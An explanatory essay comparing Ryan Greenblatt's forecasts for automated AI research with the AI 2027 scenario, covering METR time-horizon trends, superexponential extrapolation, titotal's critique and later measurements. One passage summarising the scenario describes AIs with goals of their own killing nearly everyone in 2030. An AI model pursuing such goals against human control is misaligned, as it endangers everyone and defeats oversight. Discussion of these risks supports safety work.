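# Ryan Greenblatt's AI timelines and the AI 2027 forecast of automated AI research

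## What AI 2027 forecast, and how its authors dated it

*AI 2027* (2025), by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and colleagues, is a month-by-month scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027 and surpasses the best humans at every intellectual task by the end of that year. Kokotajlo, the lead author, worked on scenario planning at OpenAI before starting the AI Futures Project, the group that produced the scenario. His 2021 forecast, *What 2026 Looks Like*, held up well by the group's own account. Lifland, who did much of the work on dates, ranks first on the all-time leaderboard of the RAND Forecasting Initiative. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, also expected AI to take over AI research, but some years later.

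The date matters to all three because AIs that can do AI research can build better AIs, which then do the research faster. Lifland explained in episode 50 of the podcast AXRP (2026) that this feedback loop could take AI from automated programming to broadly superhuman ability within months or a year. Diminishing returns slow the loop, since each further improvement takes more research than the last, and Lifland says he is quite unsure how the two effects balance.

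### Coding is not the whole of research

People in this debate give dates for several different events. The table lists these events in rough order of difficulty, though the order in the middle depends on which skills turn out hardest for AI. The dates are from the scenario's main storyline. "AI R&D" means AI research and development.

| Milestone | What it requires | Date in the scenario |
|---|---|---|
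| Automated Coder (AC) | A company would rather dismiss its software engineers than stop using AI for coding | Not used in 2025 |
| Superhuman coder (SC) | AI does the coding work of the company's best engineer 30 times faster, and 5% of the company's computing power runs 30 copies for each human engineer | March 2027 |
| AI R&D parity | A company would lose less by dismissing all its AI researchers and engineers than by going back to the AI of 2020 | Not used |
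| Full automation of AI R&D | AI does all the research and engineering, so that dismissing the human staff would barely slow the company | Not used |
| Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) | AI does the whole job of the best human AI researcher, faster and in many copies; roughly, a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI | August 2027 |
| Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) | AI at least matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks; the authors' later definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI) | Not used |
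| Superintelligent AI researcher | AI is vastly better at AI research than the best human | November 2027 |
| Artificial superintelligence | AI is vastly better than the best human at every cognitive task | December 2027 |

The first two rows concern only coding. In *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) divide AI research into implementing experiments (writing, running and monitoring the code) and selecting them (having ideas, setting priorities and interpreting results). They expect AI to master implementation first, because companies have plenty of code to train on and can easily check whether code works. They estimate that a superhuman coder makes coding about 100 times faster but algorithmic progress (getting more capability out of the same computing power) only about five times faster. This is because experiments still take time to run and people still have to decide what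 to try next.

Kokotajlo and Lifland separately forecast the time from a superhuman coder to a superhuman researcher. They give a 15% chance that the first superhuman coder is already a superhuman researcher. Otherwise, they think human researchers without AI help would need about four years to get from one to the other. They shorten this to about four months because they expect AI to speed up the work fivefold at the start and 25-fold by the end. Someone who doubts those multipliers would need to add years, not months, to a coding date before comparing it with a date for research as a whole. In the scenario's June 2027, three months after AI takes over coding, removing the remaining humans would still slow the company's research by 50%, so it has not yet reached Greenblatt's milestone of full automation.

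### The path through 2027

The scenario follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, that trains its models mainly to help with AI research. In early 2026, with its AI assistants, the company makes algorithmic progress 50% faster than people could alone. In January 2027 a model named Agent-2 triples the pace. Agent-2 is almost as good as the top human experts at research engineering, but in research taste, the skill of choosing what to try and judging the results, it only matches the 25th percentile of the company's scientists. In February China steals a copy, which narrows OpenBrain's lead.

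Agent-3, the superhuman coder, follows in March, thanks to two advances in method. One lets a model reason and remember in long strings of numbers instead of written words. The other has a model use a lot of computation to find good answers, then trains a successor to reach the same answers with less. OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies, equal to 50,000 copies of the best human coder working at 30 times human speed. Algorithmic progress speeds up only fourfold, because coding is no longer what holds it back. By June the speedup is tenfold. Agent-4, in September, is a better AI researcher than any human, and 300,000 copies of it make a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week. Superintelligence comes in December. The story then has two endings. In one, the company races on, and AIs with goals of their own kill nearly everyone in 2030. In the other, the company slows down for a few months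 and manages, with some luck, to keep its AIs on humanity's side.

Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that humans alone, with no increase in the computing power used for training, would need 19 years to get from a superhuman to a superintelligent AI researcher, and another 95 years to reach general superintelligence. They expect speed-ups of 25-fold, then 250-fold, then 2,000-fold to shorten this to months. Their uncertainty is wide, though. Even if the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, their 80% interval for superintelligence runs from June 2027 to beyond 2100.

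When AI 2027 was published, none of its authors gave the scenario's dates even odds. 2027 had been Kokotajlo's median for AGI when the writing began, meaning he thought AGI was as likely as not to arrive by then, but by publication his median had slipped to 2028. The blogger Scott Alexander, who rewrote the text for a general audience, explained in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that the team kept the earlier year because Kokotajlo still thought it was the most likely one, and because changing all the dates would have been annoying. He suggested reading the story as "what an 80th percentile fast scenario looks like". The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* gives later medians for Lifland as of April 2025, with the superhuman coder in 2030 and AGI in 2031. Kokotajlo and Lifland both went on to push their dates later, then moved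 them earlier again in 2026.

### Measuring AI in hours of human work

The date for the superhuman coder comes from *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025). Nikola Jurkovic was then a part-time intern at METR, an organisation that tests what AI models can do. The forecast relies heavily on METR's measure of progress, the time horizon.

METR's staff collect tasks, mostly in software, and time skilled people doing them. They give the same tasks to an AI model and fit a curve to its success rate, which falls as the tasks get longer. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve passes through 50%. A model with a one-hour horizon completes half of the tasks that take a skilled person an hour, though the model itself may need only minutes. The 80% horizon, the task length at which the success rate is 80%, is about five times shorter. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the Anthropic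 model that the forecast starts from, had an 80% horizon of 15 minutes.

The measure attracted forecasters because it grew so regularly. Between 2019 and 2025, the best models' 50% horizon doubled about every seven months. From 2024 on, it doubled about every three and a half to four months, though that figure rests on few models. Steady doubling makes a straight line on a logarithmic chart, and the AI Futures Project's *Beyond The Last Horizon* defends such a line as a great starting point for a forecast.

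### Extending the trend to a superhuman coder

To extend the line, Lifland and Jurkovic assume that the time horizon doubles every 4.5 months, a compromise between the long trend and the recent one. They also estimate the horizon an AI would need to reach. Lifland thinks an AI that fairly reliably does six-month tasks could take over large coding projects. But METR's tasks are tidier than real work and come with clearer feedback, and the human testers were often new to the code. He therefore sets the required horizon on METR's scale much higher, at ten years of working time, with an 80% interval from one month to 1,200 years. Jurkovic sets it at only a month and a half.

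With these central values, the forecast date depends heavily on the choice of threshold. Going from 15 minutes to Jurkovic's threshold takes about ten doublings, and going to Lifland's takes about sixteen. If every doubling takes 4.5 months, starting in March 2025, AI reaches Jurkovic's threshold at the end of 2028 and Lifland's in spring 2031. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, the dates become August 2027 and spring 2028.

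The second pair of dates assumes superexponential growth, in which the doublings themselves speed up. Suppose the first takes 6 months and each later one 10% less: 5.4 months, then 4.86, and so on. The time needed for *n* doublings is the sum of a geometric series:

6 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / (1 − 0.9) = 60 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months

Ten doublings take about 39 months, compared with 60 at a constant rate, and multiply the horizon by 1,024. Twenty take about 53 months, compared with 120. No number of doublings takes more than 60 months in total, so the horizon becomes unlimited at month 60. This limit is the first doubling time divided by the fraction by which each successive doubling time shrinks, here 6 / 0.1. With the forecast's own first doubling time of 4.5 months, the limit is 45 months, which falls in December 2028.

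On AXRP, Lifland argued that AI's horizon could become unlimited. Someone who can finish a hundred-year project needs few new skills for a 500-year one, whereas going from one-minute to five-minute tasks means learning many. Long tasks require a general ability to plan, notice mistakes and change course, and improving that ability helps at every step. He also argued that if AI beats the best human at practically everything, it should succeed at tasks of any length. A horizon that becomes infinite at a definite date must eventually grow faster than any exponential. Lifland and Jurkovic were more guarded in 2025. They pointed out that METR counts absolute success, so the measured horizon might stay finite even for a superhuman AI, and that it was unclear how far the argument applied to the next few years. Lifland gave superexponential growth a 45% chance, constant doubling 45%, and a slowdown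 10%, while Jurkovic gave them 40%, 50% and 10%.

The forecast then allows for AI speeding up research before it can do all the coding. Lifland and Jurkovic first express the distance to the superhuman coder in months of progress at the 2024 pace. In their simulation, algorithmic progress then accelerates from slightly above the 2024 rate to 8.5 times that rate in Lifland's median, or 5.5 times in Jurkovic's. This speedup applies to only half of AI progress, because they attribute the other half to growth in computing power. It makes even the case they label exponential speed up over time. The simulation's code also contained an error. In their example, the multiplier halfway along should have been 1.87, but the code produced 3.06. They reported in December 2025 that the bug had overstated the help from AI and shifted the model's median by about nine months.

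The method ends with two smaller adjustments. It adds about four months for making the AI fast and cheap enough, and subtracts about one month because companies have better models in-house than they release.

### Benchmarks and gaps

Lifland put more weight on a second method, meant to identify what a good test score leaves out. It starts from RE-Bench, a set of automatically scored AI research-engineering tasks. People given eight hours reached a median score of 0.66, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored about 0.6 when its best of many attempts was counted. Lifland and Jurkovic count a score of 1.5, roughly the level of the best human, as mastering the test, and a curve fitted to past scores reaches that level in 2026.

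From there they estimate how long AI would take, at the 2024 pace of progress, to overcome each remaining obstacle. Lifland allows 18 months for reaching month-long tasks, 3 for handling large codebases, 6 for working without ready-made tests and precise instructions, about 3 for juggling related projects and learning a company's own specialities, 7 for cost and speed, and 5.5 for anything he has overlooked. His medians add up to about 42 months, which they then shorten to account for growing help from AI. Forecasters from FutureSearch estimated the same steps, and their total is about 75 months. Among the named skills, the forecasters disagree most about working without automatic feedback, for which FutureSearch allows 18 months, Lifland 6 and Jurkovic 3. Lifland admitted that progress on easily checked benchmarks had repeatedly surprised him but had affected real work less than he would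 have expected.

The medians for the superhuman coder, with 80% intervals, came out as follows.

| Forecaster | Time-horizon method | Benchmarks and gaps | All things considered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland | 2027 (2025 to 2039) | 2028 (2025 to after 2050) | 2030 (2026 to after 2050) |
| Jurkovic | 2027 (2025 to 2033) | 2027 (2025 to 2044) | 2028 (2026 to 2040) |
| FutureSearch | None | 2032 (2026 to after 2050) | 2033 (2027 to after 2050) |

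The last column includes factors that the models omit. In *Superhuman Coding in AI 2027*, FutureSearch added about a year for government intervention or geopolitical trouble, setbacks at companies, and companies not making a superhuman coder their first priority.

### titotal's critique and the reply

In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes on the Effective Altruism Forum as titotal published a long critique of this forecast, based on the code as well as the text. The main target was the superexponential curve. It becomes infinite on the same date whatever horizon it starts from, so an AI with a horizon of one nanosecond would get there at the same time as one with a horizon of 15 minutes. The forecasters had chosen the 10% reduction by judgement and given it no uncertainty range, and their central curves fitted the historical data poorly. To show how little the data constrain the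 forecast, titotal fitted two accelerating curves to METR's eleven points. Both fitted about equally well, but one became infinite by 2030, while the other gave a horizon of a few months at that date.

titotal found other faults. The fitted RE-Bench curve never entered the simulation, which used dates the forecasters had chosen by judgement. And a chart the team had circulated as its prediction was not an output of the model. The scenario's explanation of its date likewise uses a starting horizon of 30 minutes, a first doubling of 4 months and a 15% reduction each time. With those numbers a one-year horizon arrives in early 2027; with the supplement's numbers it arrives around the turn of 2028. Part of the difference is legitimate, since the 15% includes expected help from AI, which the simulation handles separately, but the 30 minutes should have been 15.

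Lifland replied for himself and Kokotajlo. He conceded that the chart did not represent the model, withdrew one minor argument for superexponential growth, promised to clarify the text and paid titotal a $500 bounty. He did not concede the main point, arguing that data alone cannot settle when such AI will arrive, so a forecaster who leaves out every factor without good data leaves out much of what matters. He agreed that the choice of curve was fairly arbitrary, but found titotal's alternative less plausible. He also argued that someone who rejects any built-in acceleration but accepts the rest of the model should still put the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 above 10%.

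By then, Lifland had revised the model in response to comments from another critic, Peter Johnson. The median moved from August 2027 to February 2029 under the first method, and from December 2028 to March 2030 under the second. Putting a range around the 10% figure accounted for about one month of the shift. The largest change, 13 months under the first method, came from a better treatment of diminishing returns to research.

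titotal is right that METR's data cannot pick out this curve, and Greenblatt too has doubts about it. But the case for an early date does not stand or fall with the run to infinity. With Jurkovic's threshold and steady doubling at the rate METR measured from 2024 on, the required horizon arrives in early 2028, before any allowance for AI helping with the research. With Lifland's threshold and the slower trend since 2019, titotal's own extrapolation gives 2035. Both are straight lines through published data. What separates them is whether the recent pace lasts and how much a test score says about real work.

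Some of Kokotajlo's reasons for expecting the fast version predate METR's chart. According to Lifland, these were that AIs in 2024 were already very good at most things other than long tasks, that companies had barely begun to scale up training on long tasks, and that Kokotajlo could find no benchmark that would remain unsolved after 2027 if its trend continued. Lifland adds that early automation and fast progress afterward are linked. If automating coding takes only modest computing power and research, the remaining steps to superintelligence probably will too, so later progress is fastest in the scenarios where automation comes early.

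## Greenblatt's case for later automation, and his revision after GPT-5

At the start of 2025, Greenblatt gave about a 25% chance that AI would be able to fully automate AI R&D by the start of 2029, and about 50% by the start of 2033. In an interview on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, he specified that these odds were for the capability existing, whether or not a company used it. *AI 2027* has AI overtake the best human researchers in August 2027, so his forecast gave a sizable chance to something like that scenario happening a year or so late.

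In a forum comment from around January 2025, Greenblatt also gave dates for an easier milestone, AI that helps a company as much as making its human researchers work ten times faster. He gave this a 25% chance by January 2027 and a 50% chance by January 2030, and later moved those dates to October 2027 and January 2031. They are earlier than his dates for full automation because a company could reach this milestone while still needing its human researchers.

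### Why he expected automation within a decade or so

Greenblatt started from two years of AI progress. The original GPT-4, from early 2023, could complete perhaps half of the software tasks that take a person five or ten minutes. By early 2025, the best models could complete about half of the tasks that take a person an hour and a half. At the 2024 pace, they would reach tasks of 8 or 16 hours in a little under two years. He thought that once models could do week-long tasks, a company might get close to automating a research engineer's job with some additional tedious work.

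He also put some weight on a comparison with the brain. Early designs are usually less efficient than biology, so AI might first match people when its training uses somewhat more computation than a human brain performs in a lifetime. Greenblatt put the brain's lifetime total at very roughly 10²⁴ operations and the training of Grok 3, a new model from xAI, at about 3 × 10²⁶. The computation used in the largest training runs was growing about fourfold a year, so companies were moving quickly through the range in which, by this argument, AI might first match people.

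That growth could not last, which was one of his main reasons for later dates. He estimated from memory that AI accounted for 10% to 20% of production at TSMC, the leading maker of advanced chips. A share that starts at 20% and triples every year reaches 100% in about 18 months, and further growth then requires new factories. Money also limits growth, because a large technology company can spend $100 billion in a year, but spending a trillion would require very impressive results and a wider range of investors. He accepted an estimate from the research group Epoch AI that a training run in 2030 could reach 10³⁰ operations, more than 3,000 times his figure for Grok 3. He expected scaling beyond that to get much harder.

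Finding better algorithms also takes computing power, so they would not make up for slower growth in computing power. Greenblatt guessed that more computing power and better algorithms together were equivalent to a 13-fold increase in computation each year, and that this would fall to two- or threefold if computing power stopped growing. In Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025), he wrote that the slowdown might take two or three years to show up in AI progress. On this view, automation is most likely while companies are still scaling up their computing power, and if it has not happened by the early 2030s, it could take much longer.

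Other doubts were less specific. Few technologies this transformative arrive in any given four-year period. AIs learn less from doing a job than people do, and may lose track of a long project. They might also become excellent at coding, where a computer can check the answer, but still have poor research taste. Greenblatt took this last worry seriously but thought companies might overcome it. They could train AIs to predict the results of a great many small experiments, then have them write long lists of ideas and try those with the best predicted results.

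### Why 2025 might have been very fast

The case for a sudden jump rested on reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model attempts a task many times and training strengthens whatever led to success. RL suits tasks whose results are easy to check, and by early 2025 it had produced large gains in mathematics and competitive programming at little cost. Epoch estimated that the Chinese company DeepSeek had spent about $1 million on RL for its R1 model. DeepSeek had probably trained R1 only on short problems, not on software tasks with many steps. A company could therefore spend 100 times as much within a year and apply RL to longer tasks.

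Greenblatt credited this argument to a colleague, Josh Clymer. He considered the path it described the most foreseeable way to get a nearly automated research engineer by the end of 2025, though he thought that outcome unlikely. Even so, he expected time horizons to double every two to four months over the coming year, compared with about six months over the longer run. He also thought that OpenAI might not yet have tried hard to apply RL to long software tasks, and that some large pretraining runs, the earlier stage in which a model learns to predict text, might have gone wrong for fixable reasons. But RL might only bring out abilities that a model already had, in which case the easy gains could soon run out.

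### What the year brought instead

By July 2025 he was having doubts about fast progress. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4 had performed somewhat worse than he would have expected if progress were fast, and OpenAI had released nothing much better at software engineering than o3, its model from April. A few weeks before GPT-5's release, he predicted that its 50% time horizon would be 2.75 hours. A horizon above six hours would have suggested that progress was fast after all.

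METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* estimates GPT-5's horizon at around 2 hours 17 minutes, or about 25 minutes at 80% reliability. The 95% intervals are wide, at 1 to 4.5 hours for the first estimate and 8 to 65 minutes for the second.

Greenblatt published his revision that August, in Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025). He had thought it plausible that horizons would reach 8 hours by then, but GPT-5 was almost two doublings short. The doubling time in 2025 had been around 135 days, compared with 185 days in 2024 and 210 over the longer run. Progress was about 50% faster than its historical rate, but still slower than the range he had given in the interview. Companies had scaled up RL a great deal and trained several models with much more computation than GPT-4, but neither had produced a very large jump.

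Even a doubling time of 135 days may overstate the pace of progress. Greenblatt thought the data fitted a one-time bump from o3, followed by progress closer to the historical average. The two models' scores are consistent with that. The score rose from 1 hour 32 minutes for o3 in April to 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5 in August, a little over half a doubling in just under four months, or one doubling about every 200 days. The error bars are too wide for two models to establish a rate, but the scores show no sign of acceleration.

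He lowered his probability of full automation by the start of 2029 from about 25% to about 15%, and his probability of it by the start of 2033 from 50% to 45%. About half of the probability he removed from the years before 2029 moved to 2029 through 2032, and the rest moved to 2033 or later.

The 2025 rate was consistent with the AI 2027 forecasters' starting assumption. Lifland and Jurkovic had assumed that the first doubling would take 4.5 months, or about 137 days. Their early dates also depended on later doublings getting shorter, which the 2025 data did not show.

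### Extending the trend from GPT-5

For the next two years Greenblatt expected a doubling about every 170 days. The time to reach a given horizon is then:

170 days × log₂(target horizon / current horizon)

The table applies this to GPT-5's scores, counting two weeks of work as 80 hours and a month as 167.

| Target | GPT-5's horizon | Doublings needed | Time needed | Date reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
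| Two-week tasks at 50% | 2 h 17 min | 5.1 | 2.4 years | End of 2027 |
| One-month tasks at 50% | 2 h 17 min | 6.2 | 2.9 years | Mid-2028 |
| One-month tasks at 80% | 25 min | 8.6 | 4.0 years | August 2029 |

These agree with Greenblatt's results, which put two-week tasks at 50% reliability around the start of 2028 and month-long tasks at 80% reliability about four years away. The higher reliability requirement alone adds more than a year. To reach the last target by the start of 2028, AI would need 8.6 doublings in about 29 months, or one about every 100 days. Greenblatt's figure is 96 days, and a slightly longer working month would account for the difference. Either way, the pace is about double the long-run trend, and he gave it roughly a 25% chance.

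He was not very confident in a four-year extrapolation. Growth in computing power would probably slow towards the end of that period, but AI's help with research could speed up progress. He thought slightly superexponential growth was plausible even in the first two years. He also suspected that METR's tasks could not measure horizons much beyond 8 hours, so his longer figures refer to a hypothetical extension of the test with harder tasks of the same kind. METR now warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

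### From month-long tasks to full automation

Greenblatt expected automation to start speeding up AI research substantially once AI could complete month-long tasks with 80% reliability. He expected complete automation of research engineering to take well over a year more, with a median of about two years. That median already accounts for AI's help.

The gap is so long because passing METR's tidy tests is easier than doing an engineer's job. METR found that AI agents did worse on messier tasks, and that they scored substantially lower when the scoring covered the work as a whole rather than only what a program could check. Greenblatt later added that full automation means beating the best engineers at their hardest tasks, and that AI often needs more than a year to get from beating decent professionals to beating all of them. He also expected there to be many skills that are each needed for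 only a few tasks but that a company cannot do without.

He allowed between three months and a year and a half to go from automated engineering to automating the rest of the research, including the choice of what to try, since automated engineers would speed up that step. Adding his central figures to the trend gives August 2029 for month-long tasks, August 2031 for research engineering, and a date between late 2031 and early 2033 for full automation. That last range is close to the median implied by his 45% probability of full automation by the start of 2033.

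The same chain of steps explains why 2029 looked so early. Even if AI could do month-long tasks by the start of 2028, which had a 25% chance, only a year would remain for two steps that would normally take more than two years. Greenblatt thought both steps would go faster if AI had got that far so soon. But he noted that engineering might be automated quickly because it turned out to be surprisingly easy, and in that case the rest of research would lag further behind it.

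He judged it unlikely that both steps would fit, without giving a number. If the chance was below 50%, this path contributes less than 25% × 50%, or 12.5%, so part of his 15% must come from other paths, such as a breakthrough during 2028, or from rounding. He said that most futures with full automation before 2028 involve a breakthrough large enough to break the trend.

The two-year gap matters a great deal here, and it is a judgement, like the 10% shrinkage in doubling times that titotal criticised in the AI 2027 forecast. Greenblatt and Kokotajlo disagreed mainly about this gap and about whether growth would turn strongly superexponential before AI reached month-long tasks.

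### Did he read too much into one model?

A reader of the August post suggested that OpenAI might have wanted GPT-5 to match competitors' performance with the smallest possible model, put pressure on Anthropic with lower prices and avoid alarming the public, while it went on developing better models. Greenblatt replied in the comments at Redwood Research that his update was mostly not from GPT-5, and that the release had only prompted him to write up his thinking for the year. His July prediction supports this, since GPT-5 missed it by only about half an hour and he had already been worrying that his forecast had not caught up with the evidence.

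Another objection in the comments was that software benchmarks capture only a small part of real engineering. That is a fair criticism of the benchmarks, but not a reason to expect automation sooner. Greenblatt expected years to pass between AI handling month-long tasks and automating engineering, in large part because benchmarks differ from real work.

His lower figure for 2033 is easier to dispute. Another year on or above the trend made it less likely that progress was about to level off, and with a steady 170-day doubling time, AIs would reach month-long tasks with more than three years to spare. Greenblatt granted that there was a reasonable case for raising his 2033 probability, but he lowered it because he had allowed for some chance of unusually fast progress in 2025, which did not happen. The figure fell by only five points, and someone with the same evidence could defend leaving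 it at 50%.

Others thought the jump was still coming. They argued that companies had scaled up RL with poor environments (the tasks and automatic checks a model trains on), and that good ones would produce the jump. Greenblatt replied in Redwood Research's *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (2025) that the trend already included improvements to environments. He argued that a steady exponential is made up of many advances that each feel enormous to the people making them, and would slow without them. He expected companies to spend heavily on environments. A billion dollars, which he thought a large company could afford, would buy a million of them at $1,000 each. But this would take time, and he saw no reason for the benefits to arrive all at once.

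He gave a similar answer to the argument that companies had been mishandling their largest training runs. He thought fixing the mistakes was unlikely to be worth more than a fourfold increase in computation, or about half a year of normal progress. He counted perhaps two trend-breaking breakthroughs in about 20 years: deep learning at substantial scale, beginning with the image-recognition system AlexNet, and large-scale pretraining on text, beginning with GPT-1. Breakthroughs at that rate, about one a decade, were frequent enough that he did not lower his odds for the next few years much further. He also concluded that his expectations for 2025 had been too bullish, even given what he knew at the time.

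### Anthropic's prediction for early 2027

In November 2025 Greenblatt applied the same reasoning to a bolder forecast from Anthropic, which had told the White House in March that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes powerful AI as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", meaning millions of copies of a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and can work alone for days or weeks. Greenblatt estimated in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* that such AI had about a 6% chance of arriving on time.

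Greenblatt first had to make Anthropic's prediction testable. He took powerful AI to mean AI that could fully, or almost fully, automate AI R&D, do nearly all the remote scientific work of a company in most relevant fields, and do the vast majority of white-collar jobs that can be done remotely. If AI was obviously capable of none of these by the start of July 2027, the prediction would clearly have failed. Anthropic's wording varied between "expect" and "could", so he assumed it meant a probability of about 50%.

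Anthropic had published few intermediate predictions, so Greenblatt constructed some by compressing the timeline of *AI 2027*. He judged that the scenario reaches powerful AI in September 2027, and that real AI in October 2025 was about as advanced as the scenario's AI in June 2025. He then fit the 27 months between those two points in the scenario into the 17 months before March 2027, which produced the following path.

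| Date | What AI would have to do inside an AI company |
|---|---|
| October 2025 | Speed up research engineers 1.3 times |
| March 2026 | Speed them up 1.8 times and complete most day-long engineering tasks |
| June 2026 | Speed them up almost 3 times and complete most two-week tasks |
| September 2026 | Speed them up about 5 times and complete most tasks that take many months |
| December 2026 | Do all, or nearly all, of the research engineering |
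| February 2027 | Do all, or nearly all, of the AI R&D |
| March 2027 | Meet the description of powerful AI |

Greenblatt expected progress three to four times slower than this, so that December 2026 would look roughly like the table's March 2026. He predicted that by then AI would make engineers about 1.75 times as fast and would typically complete tasks that take a person nearly a day. He based the task length on METR's trend, which projected 16-hour tasks at a 50% success rate and 3-hour tasks at 80% for that date. He halved METR's figures to estimate performance on a company's own tasks, so 16 hours became 8, or one working day.

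He argued that help from AI would not close the gap in time, because even making engineers ten times faster might speed up AI progress by only about 70%. Superexponential growth could close it only by taking almost full effect within the next two doublings. The objection he found most sympathetic did not rely on trend lines. In eighteen months, AI had gone from barely being able to do multi-step software work to being decent at many kinds of it, so another eighteen months might be enough for it to learn the rest. Partly for this reason, he kept about a 15% chance that AI would be speeding up engineers more than tenfold by the end of 2026. Even if engineering were fully automated by then, he would have thought powerful AI by early 2027 less likely than not, because it might take another one to four years.

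He also said in advance how he would update. If 2026 went as he expected, he would move to slightly later dates and lower his probability of full automation before 2029. If AI was speeding up engineers threefold by June and usually completing multi-week tasks, he would move his median for full automation earlier, to around mid-2029. The measured horizons were soon above his trend. In early March, Ajeya Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) reported an estimate of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. His trend would not have reached 16 hours until nearly ten months later.

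## The two main disagreements, tested against later results

When Greenblatt lengthened his forecast in August 2025, he also listed his two biggest disagreements with Kokotajlo. The first was whether superexponential growth would cut the average doubling time to half his expected 170 days before AI could do month-long benchmark tasks with 80% reliability. Greenblatt gave this a 10% to 15% chance and put Kokotajlo's figure at about 35%. The second was how long it would take to go from those benchmark tasks to fully automating research engineering. Greenblatt's median was about two years, even after allowing for AI's help and possible superexponential growth, while Kokotajlo expected a shorter gap.

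The first point alone changes the forecast date by two years. With a doubling every 85 days instead of every 170, AI would reach those tasks in August 2027 instead of August 2029.

### Would the doublings get shorter?

Lifland makes the main argument for acceleration, which is that someone who can finish a very long project needs few new skills for a longer one. Greenblatt accepted this for long enough tasks but disputed how early it applies. He thought that people who can do tasks of a few months can also do tasks of a few years, but that skill at tasks of a day or a week is not enough for a task of several months. He also expected AIs' skills to start generalizing to longer tasks at a later point on this scale than people's do.

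His other reason was that the horizon had already doubled many times and a plain exponential still fitted well, so he saw little support for a more complicated curve. METR had found that, for models released between 2019 and March 2025, an exponential fitted much better than a hyperbola, which, like the AI 2027 forecasters' curve, becomes infinite at a definite date. GPT-5 added to the doubts. A reader replying to tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, pointed out that a superexponential line on a chart of the AI 2027 forecast reached four hours at 80% reliability by the end of 2025. That is almost ten times GPT-5's 25 minutes.

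Readers of Greenblatt's August post disagreed about whether each doubling of the length of tasks AIs can do gets easier. One expected that AIs good at short tasks, including the short task of deciding what to do next, would at some point become able to do much longer ones. Another replied that an AI could be able to do every piece of a project without knowing which pieces the project needs. A third agreed that each doubling gets easier in some ways, but thought that training gets harder. An AI learning to do eight-month tasks might take more than two months to make a single attempt, which would make a two-month doubling time difficult to sustain.

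### Months of software work in a single run

By April 2026 Greenblatt had changed his mind about part of this. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* ("SWE" is software engineering), he described having AIs work on two software projects that would each take people 3 to 30 person-years. He wrote a program to coordinate the AIs, spent an hour or two on instructions, and then left them mostly alone.

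The AIs completed what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work. In one project, they matched or nearly matched a large commercial program in some respects, though their version had bugs and lacked some features. In the other, they were on course to produce something impressive but mostly worse than the best open-source equivalent. The code was low quality. Greenblatt also had to remind the AIs of their priorities and push them to continue when they declared the work finished too early.

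He had seen similar results elsewhere, including a compiler for the programming language C that Claude wrote almost entirely on its own. From these results he estimated that the best public models had a 50% horizon of between a month and several years as of 1 March 2026. This estimate covers only software tasks that are easy and cheap to verify and need few new ideas, and it assumes a budget similar to the cost of a person doing the work. He put the horizon on such tasks at around 20 times the horizon on METR's tasks, and thought a factor well above 100 was plausible. He had expected a factor of about 4, and he named this as a key mistake. METR estimated a horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, so a factor of 20 gives about six weeks of full-time work.

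In his explanation, the AI first writes tests for the program it has to build. It then changes the program, runs the tests and fixes whatever fails until its budget runs out. A bad decision wastes time but rarely ruins the project, because a later test exposes it. The tests can be wrong too, so several AIs can write them separately or keep improving them as the work goes on.

Greenblatt had already expected that companies could train their models better on tasks that are easy to check. He had not fully accounted for a second benefit, which is that the AI can check its own work as it goes, and he now thought this mattered more. He ranked tasks that a company can score but the AI cannot check for itself much closer to hard-to-check tasks than to tasks where the AI can run its own tests.

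This also gave him a reason to think superexponential growth had begun. An AI that keeps noticing and fixing its mistakes can finish a project of any length, so beyond some point each doubling of the horizon is easier than the last. Tests make mistakes easy to notice, so an AI can reach that point with less general ability. Greenblatt concluded that 50% horizons on easy-to-verify tasks were well into the superexponential range and had entered it somewhat earlier than his median forecast. He predicted horizons of years to decades on such tasks by the end of 2026.

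Greenblatt's evidence supports the mechanism better than it supports accelerating growth in the horizon. A horizon 20 times METR's doesn't show acceleration by itself, because if the factor stayed at 20, the doubling time would be the same on both kinds of task. Showing acceleration would require testing a series of models on the same long tasks. Greenblatt had a few large projects, whose details he kept private, and his own judgement of how much work they represented. His findings are also for a 50% success rate, whereas he and Kokotajlo had disagreed about tasks at 80% reliability. Even on easy-to-verify work, Greenblatt thought the 90% horizon was much lower, more like hours or days. Kokotajlo had given early acceleration more than twice the probability that Greenblatt had, and the findings still favour him, but only for easy-to-verify work at a 50% success rate.

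### METR's longer tasks

METR's measurements form a more regular series. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026) reported that public models had reached 50% horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. It estimated a doubling time of about 3.6 months (110 days). The table compares the paper's result with the horizons that different growth rates would give, starting from GPT-5's 2 hours 17 minutes in August 2025.

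| Growth after GPT-5 | 50% horizon on 20 November 2026 |
|---|---|
| A doubling every 170 days, as Greenblatt expected | About 15 hours |
| A doubling every 110 days | About 45 hours |
| A first doubling of 123 days, with each later one 10% shorter | About 55 hours |
| METR's result on its new tasks | Up to 27 hours |

The third row is one version of the case Kokotajlo considered about 35% likely. It uses the AI 2027 forecast's 10% reduction, and its doublings average 85 days before reaching month-long tasks at 80% reliability.

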